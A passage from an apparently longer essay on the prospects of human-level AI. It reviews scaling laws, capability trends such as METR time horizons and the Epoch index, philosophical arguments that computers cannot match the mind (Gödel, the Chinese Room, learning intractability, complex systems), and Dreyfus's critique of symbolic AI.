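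His better evidence came from programs that read printed text. When common computers reached about 10 MIPS, the programs relied on descriptions of letter shapes that programmers had written by hand. Above 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones later learned everything that way. Extra computing power had replaced some of the knowledge that Hanson thought programmers would have to supply.

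### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from trial and reward), turned this pattern into a general claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation", by which he meant search and learning, "are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

Sutton thought researchers miss this because of the length of a research project. Over a few years the available computing power is roughly fixed, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to get a better result. Over a longer period computation becomes far cheaper, and the hand-built knowledge gets in the way. He gave four examples:

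- In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Deep Blue won with massive search.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Programs succeeded about 20 years after Deep Blue, with large-scale search and with learning from games that they played against themselves.
- In speech recognition, some entrants to a DARPA competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation beat them, and neural networks later did better still with even less built-in knowledge.
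- In computer vision, early programs searched for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks replaced them and learned their own features from images.

This is good evidence about whether a hand-built method or one that can use more computation is likely to do better. Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, had drawn a similar conclusion about the 1990s and early 2000s. Hardware was becoming about 1,000 times faster per euro each decade, and he saw few if any fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms in that period. He also credited the web, which gave researchers far more data.

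But Sutton picked his examples after the results were in, and he did not look for cases where heavy computation had failed. The winning systems also contained more human knowledge than the lesson suggests. Moravec noted that Deep Blue had a database of openings, and that grandmasters had helped its builders tune how it scored positions. Vision networks use convolution, which applies the same detector at every place in an image. People built this in, so the networks don't have to learn that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner.

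The lesson could also hold even if today's systems are a dead end. It favours general methods that improve with more computation, but does not identify which of them will reach human level. Sutton later became a critic of large language models.

### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers have measured how much scale helps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes at OpenAI and recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is zero for a perfect predictor and rises as predictions get worse. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a simple formula:

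L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the average loss, and N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. N_c is a constant whose value depends on how the text is split into tokens. It was about 8.8 × 10¹³ in their experiments. The exponent α, which was about 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows.

For a model with a billion parameters, N_c / N is 88,000, and the loss is 88,000 to the power 0.076, or about 2.38. With ten billion parameters, the loss is about 1.99. This means the model's typical (geometric average) probability for the correct next token rises from about 9 percent to about 14 percent.

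Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.050. The trends held over several orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network made little difference. Laboratories could therefore estimate how much better a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

Because these exponents are small, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5 percent. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computation if the builders divide it well between model size and data.

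Kaplan and colleagues got that division wrong. They recommended using most of any extra computation for bigger models. With ten times the computation, the model would be about 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann, Rae and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each in this case. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same computation as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other teams have since replicated the equal-growth result, although the best ratio of text to parameters depends on the quality of the text.

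The correction also resolved most of a conflict in the original work. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formula for computation eventually predicted a lower loss than their formula for data allowed. They expected the laws to break down by the point where the two predictions crossed, at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. The conflict arose because their method increased data so slowly as computation grew. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing data with the square root of computation, which requires much more text. The data formula then gives an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or about 0.048, which nearly matches the 0.050 for computation.

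Scaling laws summarize experiments, and nobody has derived them from a theory that guarantees they will continue to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls them local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental settings. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations and more computation cannot reveal which one the writer chose.

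### From prediction error to ability

The formula does not give a loss at which a model becomes as capable as a person. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. They also warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

The main difficulty is that the loss is an average over every token. A model can lower it by getting better at spelling, common phrases or a newspaper's house style. In a long calculation, one wrong digit barely changes the average but ruins the answer. Two models with the same loss might therefore differ greatly in how well they reason.

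A modest drop in the error rate can also turn an unreliable assistant into a useful one, a change no one can see from the loss alone. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake spoils it. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent of the time.

Some abilities may depend on experience that text does not provide. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the AI news publication Transformer, uses driving as its example. The writer passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice. Language models have been trained on a vast amount of writing about driving and still cannot drive, while the separate system in Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles. Human-level AI does not have to be able to drive,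 but the number of examples a system needs still matters, because an adult can learn a new office job from a few weeks of instruction.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

Direct measurements of ability are better evidence than the loss. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to the time people needed. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

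METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a longer recent doubling time, about 4.2 months, for the stricter horizon at which systems succeed 80 percent of the time.

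METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks cannot show whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 160, a working month, in a little over a year. Sarma and colleagues treat a similar threshold, the autonomous completion of software projects lasting several weeks, as a reason to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

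A system with a long time horizon could still fall short of human-level AI. The horizon is based on succeeding half the time, which is too unreliable for most jobs. METR's tasks also have clearer goals and more definite scoring than most jobs, and they provide little evidence about work outside software.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, so it can still compare models after the easier tests stop being informative. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a best score of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began a limited release in September 2026, scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last two scores imply a gain of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 for the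 period since 2024. But no score on the index marks human level, so extending the trend doesn't show when AI will reach it.

These results count strongly against the view that progress had stalled. They are weaker evidence that scaling alone produced the progress. Epoch dates the faster growth from about April 2024, and later that year OpenAI introduced models trained by trial and reward to reason at length before answering. This training fits Sutton's lesson, since it is a general learning method that uses more computation. But the results only partly support a claim made in 2020 that bigger text predictors would be enough, since the training method also changed.

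### Cost and the prospect of slowing

Long reasoning also changes who pays for progress. A laboratory pays to train a model once, but users pay for its reasoning on every task. If a system gets better mainly by reasoning for longer, its score can rise while each answer becomes more expensive. Faster chips and more efficient models lower the cost of any given ability. A chart that shows only the best scores leaves out both of these changes in cost.

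Rising costs matter most for forecasts of HLMI, since an AI system that matched an accountant but cost more to run would not qualify.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. The scaling laws give this forecast some support, because each equal percentage cut in the loss requires multiplying the computation again, and spending cannot keep multiplying for long before the size of the economy limits it. Epoch's index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, but a trend that depends on rapidly growing investment could look steady until the investment stops growing.

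Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped build AlexNet, also thinks the easy gains from scale are over. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The same article found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Both views could be right, since scaling could keep improving AI and still leave something out.

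## Arguments that no computer program can do it

People who doubt that scaling will be enough can still expect a different kind of program to succeed. A smaller group of philosophers and scientists think that no program can match the human mind, or that nobody could ever find one that does. Their arguments start from very different premises, and some of them, even if sound, would not rule out human-level AI but only something much narrower. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist David Deutsch do not belong to this group. People often misread Dreyfus as a member, but he did not claim that AI was impossible, and Deutsch thinks it is possible but needs a philosophical breakthrough.

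### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with rules for deriving further statements. The rules are exact enough for a machine to apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system that covers simple arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in this system". This statement, now called the system's Gödel sentence, is strictly speaking about whole numbers. Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, so that "no proof of this formula exists" becomes "no number has a certain arithmetical property".

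A consistent system cannot prove its Gödel sentence. If it did, it could check the proof and so also prove that the sentence is provable. That is the negation of the sentence, so the system would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true, because it is equivalent to the claim that the system cannot prove it.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

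1. Any machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and the machine can produce as true only what the system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine, a mind can do something that the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of a mind.

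An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this makes a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds such sentences forever must follow a finite rule, and the system that includes that rule has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas thought he didn't need to beat them all, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine, and he only has to find a fault in that one.

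The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that conditional as well. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. A person might know this about a short list of axioms in a textbook, but the system that matters here would describe everything a human mind can work out, and nobody could check all of it for consistency. Mathematicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which looked like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory.

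Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's test could not distinguish such a machine from a person. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and drop one of the two beliefs when they notice the conflict, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, since they have to assume it to think.

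This is a fair description of how people reason, but it shows only that they try to be consistent. Lucas's argument requires that they succeed and know that they have. A program can also withdraw its mistakes. Lucas was probably right that a self-correcting program would still have a blind spot, since someone could write the sentence "this program will never settle on accepting this sentence". But a person would have to know that the program never settles on a falsehood to be sure that the sentence is true, which is the original difficulty.

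People may have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence that meant roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody would infer from this that Lucas's readers have a kind of mind that he lacks.

### Penrose's second attempt

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He stressed that mathematicians don't follow obscure rules on trust, because they can break a proof into steps that are each simple and obvious. That is true of proofs, but the rules that produce a mathematician's thoughts could be too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole.

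His second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), begins with an attempt to show that the brain can do at least one thing no computer ever can, as Plus Magazine summarised it. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two separate Gödel arguments in the book and thought the second, which most readers had ignored, much more interesting. It does not require anyone to inspect the machine:

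1. Suppose a formal system F captures every method of proof that a mathematician can use. (Penrose's shorthand for this, quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), was "I am F".)
2. The mathematician knows that her methods are sound, meaning that they never lead to false conclusions.
3. So, on the supposition that she is F, she can conclude that F is sound. She can also conclude that F stays sound when she adds the statement "I am F" to it. Call the enlarged system F′.
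4. She can therefore see, on the same supposition, that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But F′ contains everything she can establish on that supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

However, the contradiction depends on assuming both that F captures the mathematician's reasoning and that she knows for certain that her reasoning is sound. Penrose rejected the first assumption, but rejecting the second resolves the contradiction just as well. Gödel gave an independent reason to reject the second, because he also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the mathematician is such a system, she cannot have the certainty that Penrose attributes to her.

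It is also unclear how much the Gödel argument would rule out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, it would refute the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as people. That is correct if "the same" means exactly the same. But Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects and conceded that the question they could not answer was trivial. A typical adult can do her job without ever assessing a Gödel sentence. Penrose believed that ordinary understanding relies on the same non-computational insight, which would make the result far more important, but Gödel's theorem doesn't support that claim.

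Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might develop a mind of its own. He would then have stopped calling it a machine, because he defined a machine as something whose behaviour follows from its parts and their rules. So building a thinking artefact would not have refuted him.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about whether a program can understand, not what it can do. His immediate target was work by Roger Schank's group at Yale on programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers said that the program therefore understood the story.

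Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. He later set out the reasoning in steps much like these:

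1. A program operates on symbols only by their form, such as their shape and order.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what the symbols mean.
3. Operating on symbols by their form is not enough to give anyone a grasp of their meaning.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle uses the room to argue that form is not enough for meaning. Defenders of AI answered with the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one component and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and paper, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does.

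Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But Searle assumes that the man must have access to everything that goes on in his head. Someone could ask the man in English what his favourite food is and get one answer, then ask in Chinese and get another. Even if he honestly said in English that he understood no Chinese, that wouldn't settle whether the process answering in Chinese understood it.

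Imagining one man with a book also makes the process seem much simpler than it is. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs around 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce a single token. At one operation per second, Searle would spend more than 6,000 years on each token. Intuitions about a man shuffling cards may be a poor guide to a process of that size, though this does not prove that the system understands.

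According to the robot reply, the symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the computer were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers in the right way. Searle answered that this concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough. He added that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside wouldn't know that they came from a camera. His first point is fair, but his second again relies on what the man knows, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply.

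Searle allowed that a machine could think. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as accepting that our bodies and brains are machines. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their physical powers, so an artificial device with the same powers would understand too. He thought a simulation of a brain would not, just as a simulated rainstorm makes no one wet. Rapaport disagrees, and thinks that emulating an information process can amount to carrying it out, as when a simulated calculator adds. Much of the disagreement is over whether understanding is more like a physical process such as rain or an information process such as addition.

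Since Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, no exam result, conversation or scientific discovery by a machine could count against him. Failures by machines don't support him either. The Chinese Room can't support the prediction, for which people sometimes cite it, that language models will fail at some task because they lack understanding. If good answers required understanding, the room as Searle described it could not exist. His conclusion is compatible with human-level AI. If he is right, such an AI could do its work without understanding any of it, which would matter to anyone wondering whether it has a mind.

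### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument, as Lucas and Searle do not, that human thinking is a form of computation. On that assumption, a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they argue that no one could find it by machine learning in any feasible time.

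They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations paired with what people did in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The size of her program has some upper limit. She needs a reasonable chance of finding a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are human-like, the program only has to choose one of those 5 slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

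A method counts as tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The argument is then:

1. A tractable method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also give a tractable method for a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. Perfect-vs-Chance has no tractable method.
3. So Dr. Ingenia's problem has none either.
4. Real engineers have worse data and aim higher, so they cannot build human-like AI by learning in any feasible time.

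In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. It is promised that either an efficient program below a certain size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. A solver with a good learning method could tell which is true by running the method on some examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist.

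The proof that this problem is hard comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which showed that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists, but no one has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one general capacity such as language or reasoning. They call present systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say that rigorous tests will expose them.

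*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found a gap in the step from Perfect-vs-Chance to Dr. Ingenia's problem. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's examples as samples of human behaviour, but their proof needs a method that works on any examples a fast program could generate, including ones designed to look random. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those. The theorem therefore shows that no tractable method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

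Guerzhoy tested the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of images in ImageNet", the image collection used in the contest AlexNet won in 2012. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those images is intractable, yet neural networks do it. The proof would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. The mistake is like calling a particular puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles.

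The best reply is that human behaviour may be varied enough to include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people can, in principle, carry out any computation with pen and paper. For example, someone could encrypt a message by hand, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that it isn't obvious that people can execute arbitrary procedures in their heads. If the data include the steps on paper, learning may become easy. If the data leave out a secret key, failing to guess the result is uninteresting, because a human colleague couldn't guess it either.

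The theorem is even harder to apply to real human behaviour because children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, helped by whatever structure they are born with. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with that structure built in. If the brain computes, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, at least one feasible method already works, although engineers may never discover it.

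Language models also seem to meet the theorem's very low standard for one kind of behaviour, writing. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues implies that a model with ten billion parameters gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 14 percent, compared with 0.002 percent for random guessing among some 50,000 tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their result concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't contradict it. In that case, the theorem alone cannot show that systems will fail at the level of complexity people deal with.

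Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to object when companies present it as inevitable, but they have not proved it infeasible.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The broadest of these claims comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Walid Saba (2022), in a review of the book, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) also praised its main argument as original. In outline:

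1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than "complicated". In a complex system, averages taken over space and time leave out information about how the system behaves, and its next state depends on much more than the last step or two. They think statistical models, including neural networks, cannot fit data from such systems. Conversation is one of their main examples, because they think no sample of past conversations can adequately train a model for every new one.

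Rapaport's main objection is that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that modelling them is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean logical impossibility, and compare it to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no such proof. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that the discovery needed here would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that prehistoric people could not have imagined calculus either. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, which describes such systems as "algorithmic".

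Even if the brain is impossible to model exactly, the argument holds only if emulating it is the only route to human-level AI. Rapaport sees no reason to accept this. People vary, and an AI only has to perform somewhere within the human range, by whatever method. That could be much easier than modeling a brain exactly. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but it can generate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, an AI could hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said.

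Landgrebe and Smith reply that approximate models drift exponentially away from reality, and that inexact predictions are not good enough for complex tasks in natural environments. They want self-driving cars, for instance, to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have. People also act on partial and inaccurate ideas of the world and correct them as they go, and a machine that keeps receiving new information can do the same.

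Their claims about conversation can be checked against evidence, unlike Searle's claim about understanding. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, taken as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. It and its successors make mistakes, so a defender can still object that they don't respond appropriately in every conversation, but people also misread conversations. The dependence of a conversation on more than its last step or two is clearly no obstacle in itself, since a language model's output can depend on thousands of earlier tokens.

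### What the arguments would forbid

Of the four arguments, only the argument from complex systems would directly rule out human-level AI. The argument about learning would rule out just one way of building it, though it is the way most laboratories are trying.

| Argument | What it would forbid, if sound | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel argument | A machine that can recognise every mathematical truth a human mind can | A machine that does a typical adult's work, and much of it better |
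| Chinese Room | Understanding that comes from running a program alone | A program that behaves exactly like someone who understands, or an artificial brain that does understand |
| Intractability of learning | Finding a program that behaves even roughly like a person, in feasible time, from examples of human behaviour | Useful systems for narrow tasks, and human-like programs that exist in principle |
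| Complex systems | Any AI that equals human intelligence | Systems for narrow tasks, especially those with strict rules |

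## Dreyfus and Brooks on skill and the body

Most people cannot say how they recognise a friend's face or keep their balance on a bicycle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that nearly all intelligence rests on such skills and nobody could turn them into explicit rules. If he was right, symbolic AI would fail however fast computers became, although some other kind of machine might succeed.

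Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's work there, and he decided it was on the wrong track. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) drew much of his evidence from Newell and Simon's own records of people thinking aloud.

### The abilities he said programs lacked

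Dreyfus called one of these abilities fringe consciousness, which means taking account of things without attending to them. In one record, a chess player first notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves one at a time, as a program would. Newell and Simon thought people considered fewer than 100 positions per move, which left little room for checking every piece first. They assumed that such noticing was a fast unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why, if so, the player would switch to a slow conscious search just when he had found the rook. He thought the whole board, at the edge of the player's attention, made one area look promising.

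Papert (1968) replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that people's impressions of their own thinking are poor evidence about how it works. For example, a clear blue sky looks continuous, though the eye detects it with separate receptors. This is a good reply to the claim that the player was not searching, but Newell and Simon also had no direct evidence that he was searching.

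Dreyfus also thought programs could not tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. A student working on a logic exercise realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct the step. GPS, on the same exercise, applied the rule again. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in the program corresponded to what the student did. They had a planning program that ignored unimportant details, but it relied on the programmers' own division of twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought that making this division was the part that took insight.

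Another ability was ambiguity tolerance, or understanding something well enough for the purpose without settling every possible meaning. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a scientist at a bomb test. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a similar example from translation. When a boy is looking for his toy box and "the box was in the pen", readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, because it would need a universal encyclopedia.

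Dreyfus thought that people combine these abilities when they recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne. They compare it with a typical Cézanne, and there may be no list of features that all his paintings share.

### Why more rules would not help

Dreyfus expected that giving the program more facts and rules would fail, and he used betting on horses to show why. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the decisive one.

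Programmers could add a rule for deciding which facts are relevant, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end. Definitions can also be circular. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger.

Papert pointed out that any human bettor will also sometimes miss the decisive fact. He called this kind of comparison the "superhuman human fallacy", because it holds machines to a standard that no person meets. His objection shows that the argument is not a proof, but the practical difficulty was real, since people are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant facts and the programs of 1965 were not. AI researchers soon ran into a version of this difficulty, the frame problem of how a program can know what an action leaves unchanged without checking everything.

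### Four assumptions

The 1965 paper attributes a single "associationist assumption" to AI researchers, that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus divided this into four:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information with something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
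- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can describe everything people know how to do, whether or not people follow those rules.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which can be stated independently of its context.

There was already reason to doubt the biological assumption in 1965, when Dreyfus cited evidence that the junctions between nerve cells add up graded signals before a cell fires. But AI did not depend on the assumption, because a digital computer can also add up graded signals.

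The psychological assumption matters more to psychologists than to engineers. Dreyfus imagined a chemical solution settling into equilibrium, a result that a computer can calculate from equations although the solution itself calculates nothing. Similarly, a program might reproduce skilled behaviour by rules that no skilled person uses. An engineer therefore needs only the epistemological assumption and enough of the ontological one to give the program something to work on. Dreyfus gave strong examples against both of these assumptions but did not prove either one false.

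### The first-step fallacy

A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, defined the first-step fallacy as treating any success with a simple system as "the first step to a practical, intelligent machine". Dreyfus later used the name and credited Bar-Hillel with the idea. He had already made the same point in his 1965 paper, without the name, by joking that if any movement towards the goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

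Dreyfus had plenty of examples. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, after early success with mechanical dictionaries. Bar-Hillel observed that the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the simplest ones. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

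This record justified doubting the forecasts, but early success followed by slow progress also occurs in fields that eventually succeed. To show that AI's early successes were not progress toward human-level intelligence, Dreyfus needed a reason to think the remaining problems were of a different kind. The abilities he described therefore matter more to his argument than the joke about climbing a tree. Papert thought Dreyfus had mistaken a maturing field for a stagnant one, and compared AI to aviation, where early aviators built whole aeroplanes but later engineers worked on specific problems and might never build one. Papert also complained that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the tiny machines of the first decade, without asking what one a million times larger could do.

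### What "digital computer" meant

Dreyfus often wrote about what a "digital computer" could not do. Muehlhauser takes the term to mean one programmed with the symbolic techniques of the time, and notes that others, including Shannon, used such terms just as loosely.

The best support for this reading comes in the middle of the paper, where Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle solve the equations that describe it. He rejected this only as a practical plan, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would have taken far too long. So he did not think digital hardware made intelligence impossible.

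Other passages don't fit this reading well. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition", and that in the long run researchers should think about "non-digital automata". In a later essay, which Papert quotes, he said outright that he was trying to show that digital computers cannot produce intelligent behaviour.

The most likely explanation is that Dreyfus saw only two ways to use a digital computer. It could apply rules to explicit facts, which he thought would fail, or it could simulate the brain's physics, which was out of reach. He overlooked that it could also run a neural network. So Muehlhauser is right about what Dreyfus's arguments support, but Dreyfus often claimed more than they support.

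### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. Papert, who arranged the game, reports that the newsletter SIGART printed the moves with only one comment, a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

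He was right about that sentence. In context, Dreyfus was describing the programs of 1965 and mocking Simon's forecast that a computer would be world champion by 1967. The best known of those programs, by Newell, Shaw and Simon, had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Dreyfus also said that the enormous number of possibilities in a finite game like chess was only a practical objection, and that a person using a machine to work out the details would be a formidable player.

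But the protest does not clear Dreyfus completely. He classed chess among the activities that he thought digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and wrote that significant developments there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He also wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Mac Hack was early evidence against this, and Deep Blue later refuted the claim that chess needed a new kind of computer, largely by using the brute-force counting that Dreyfus had expected to reach its limits.

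### A hostile reception and a later reassessment

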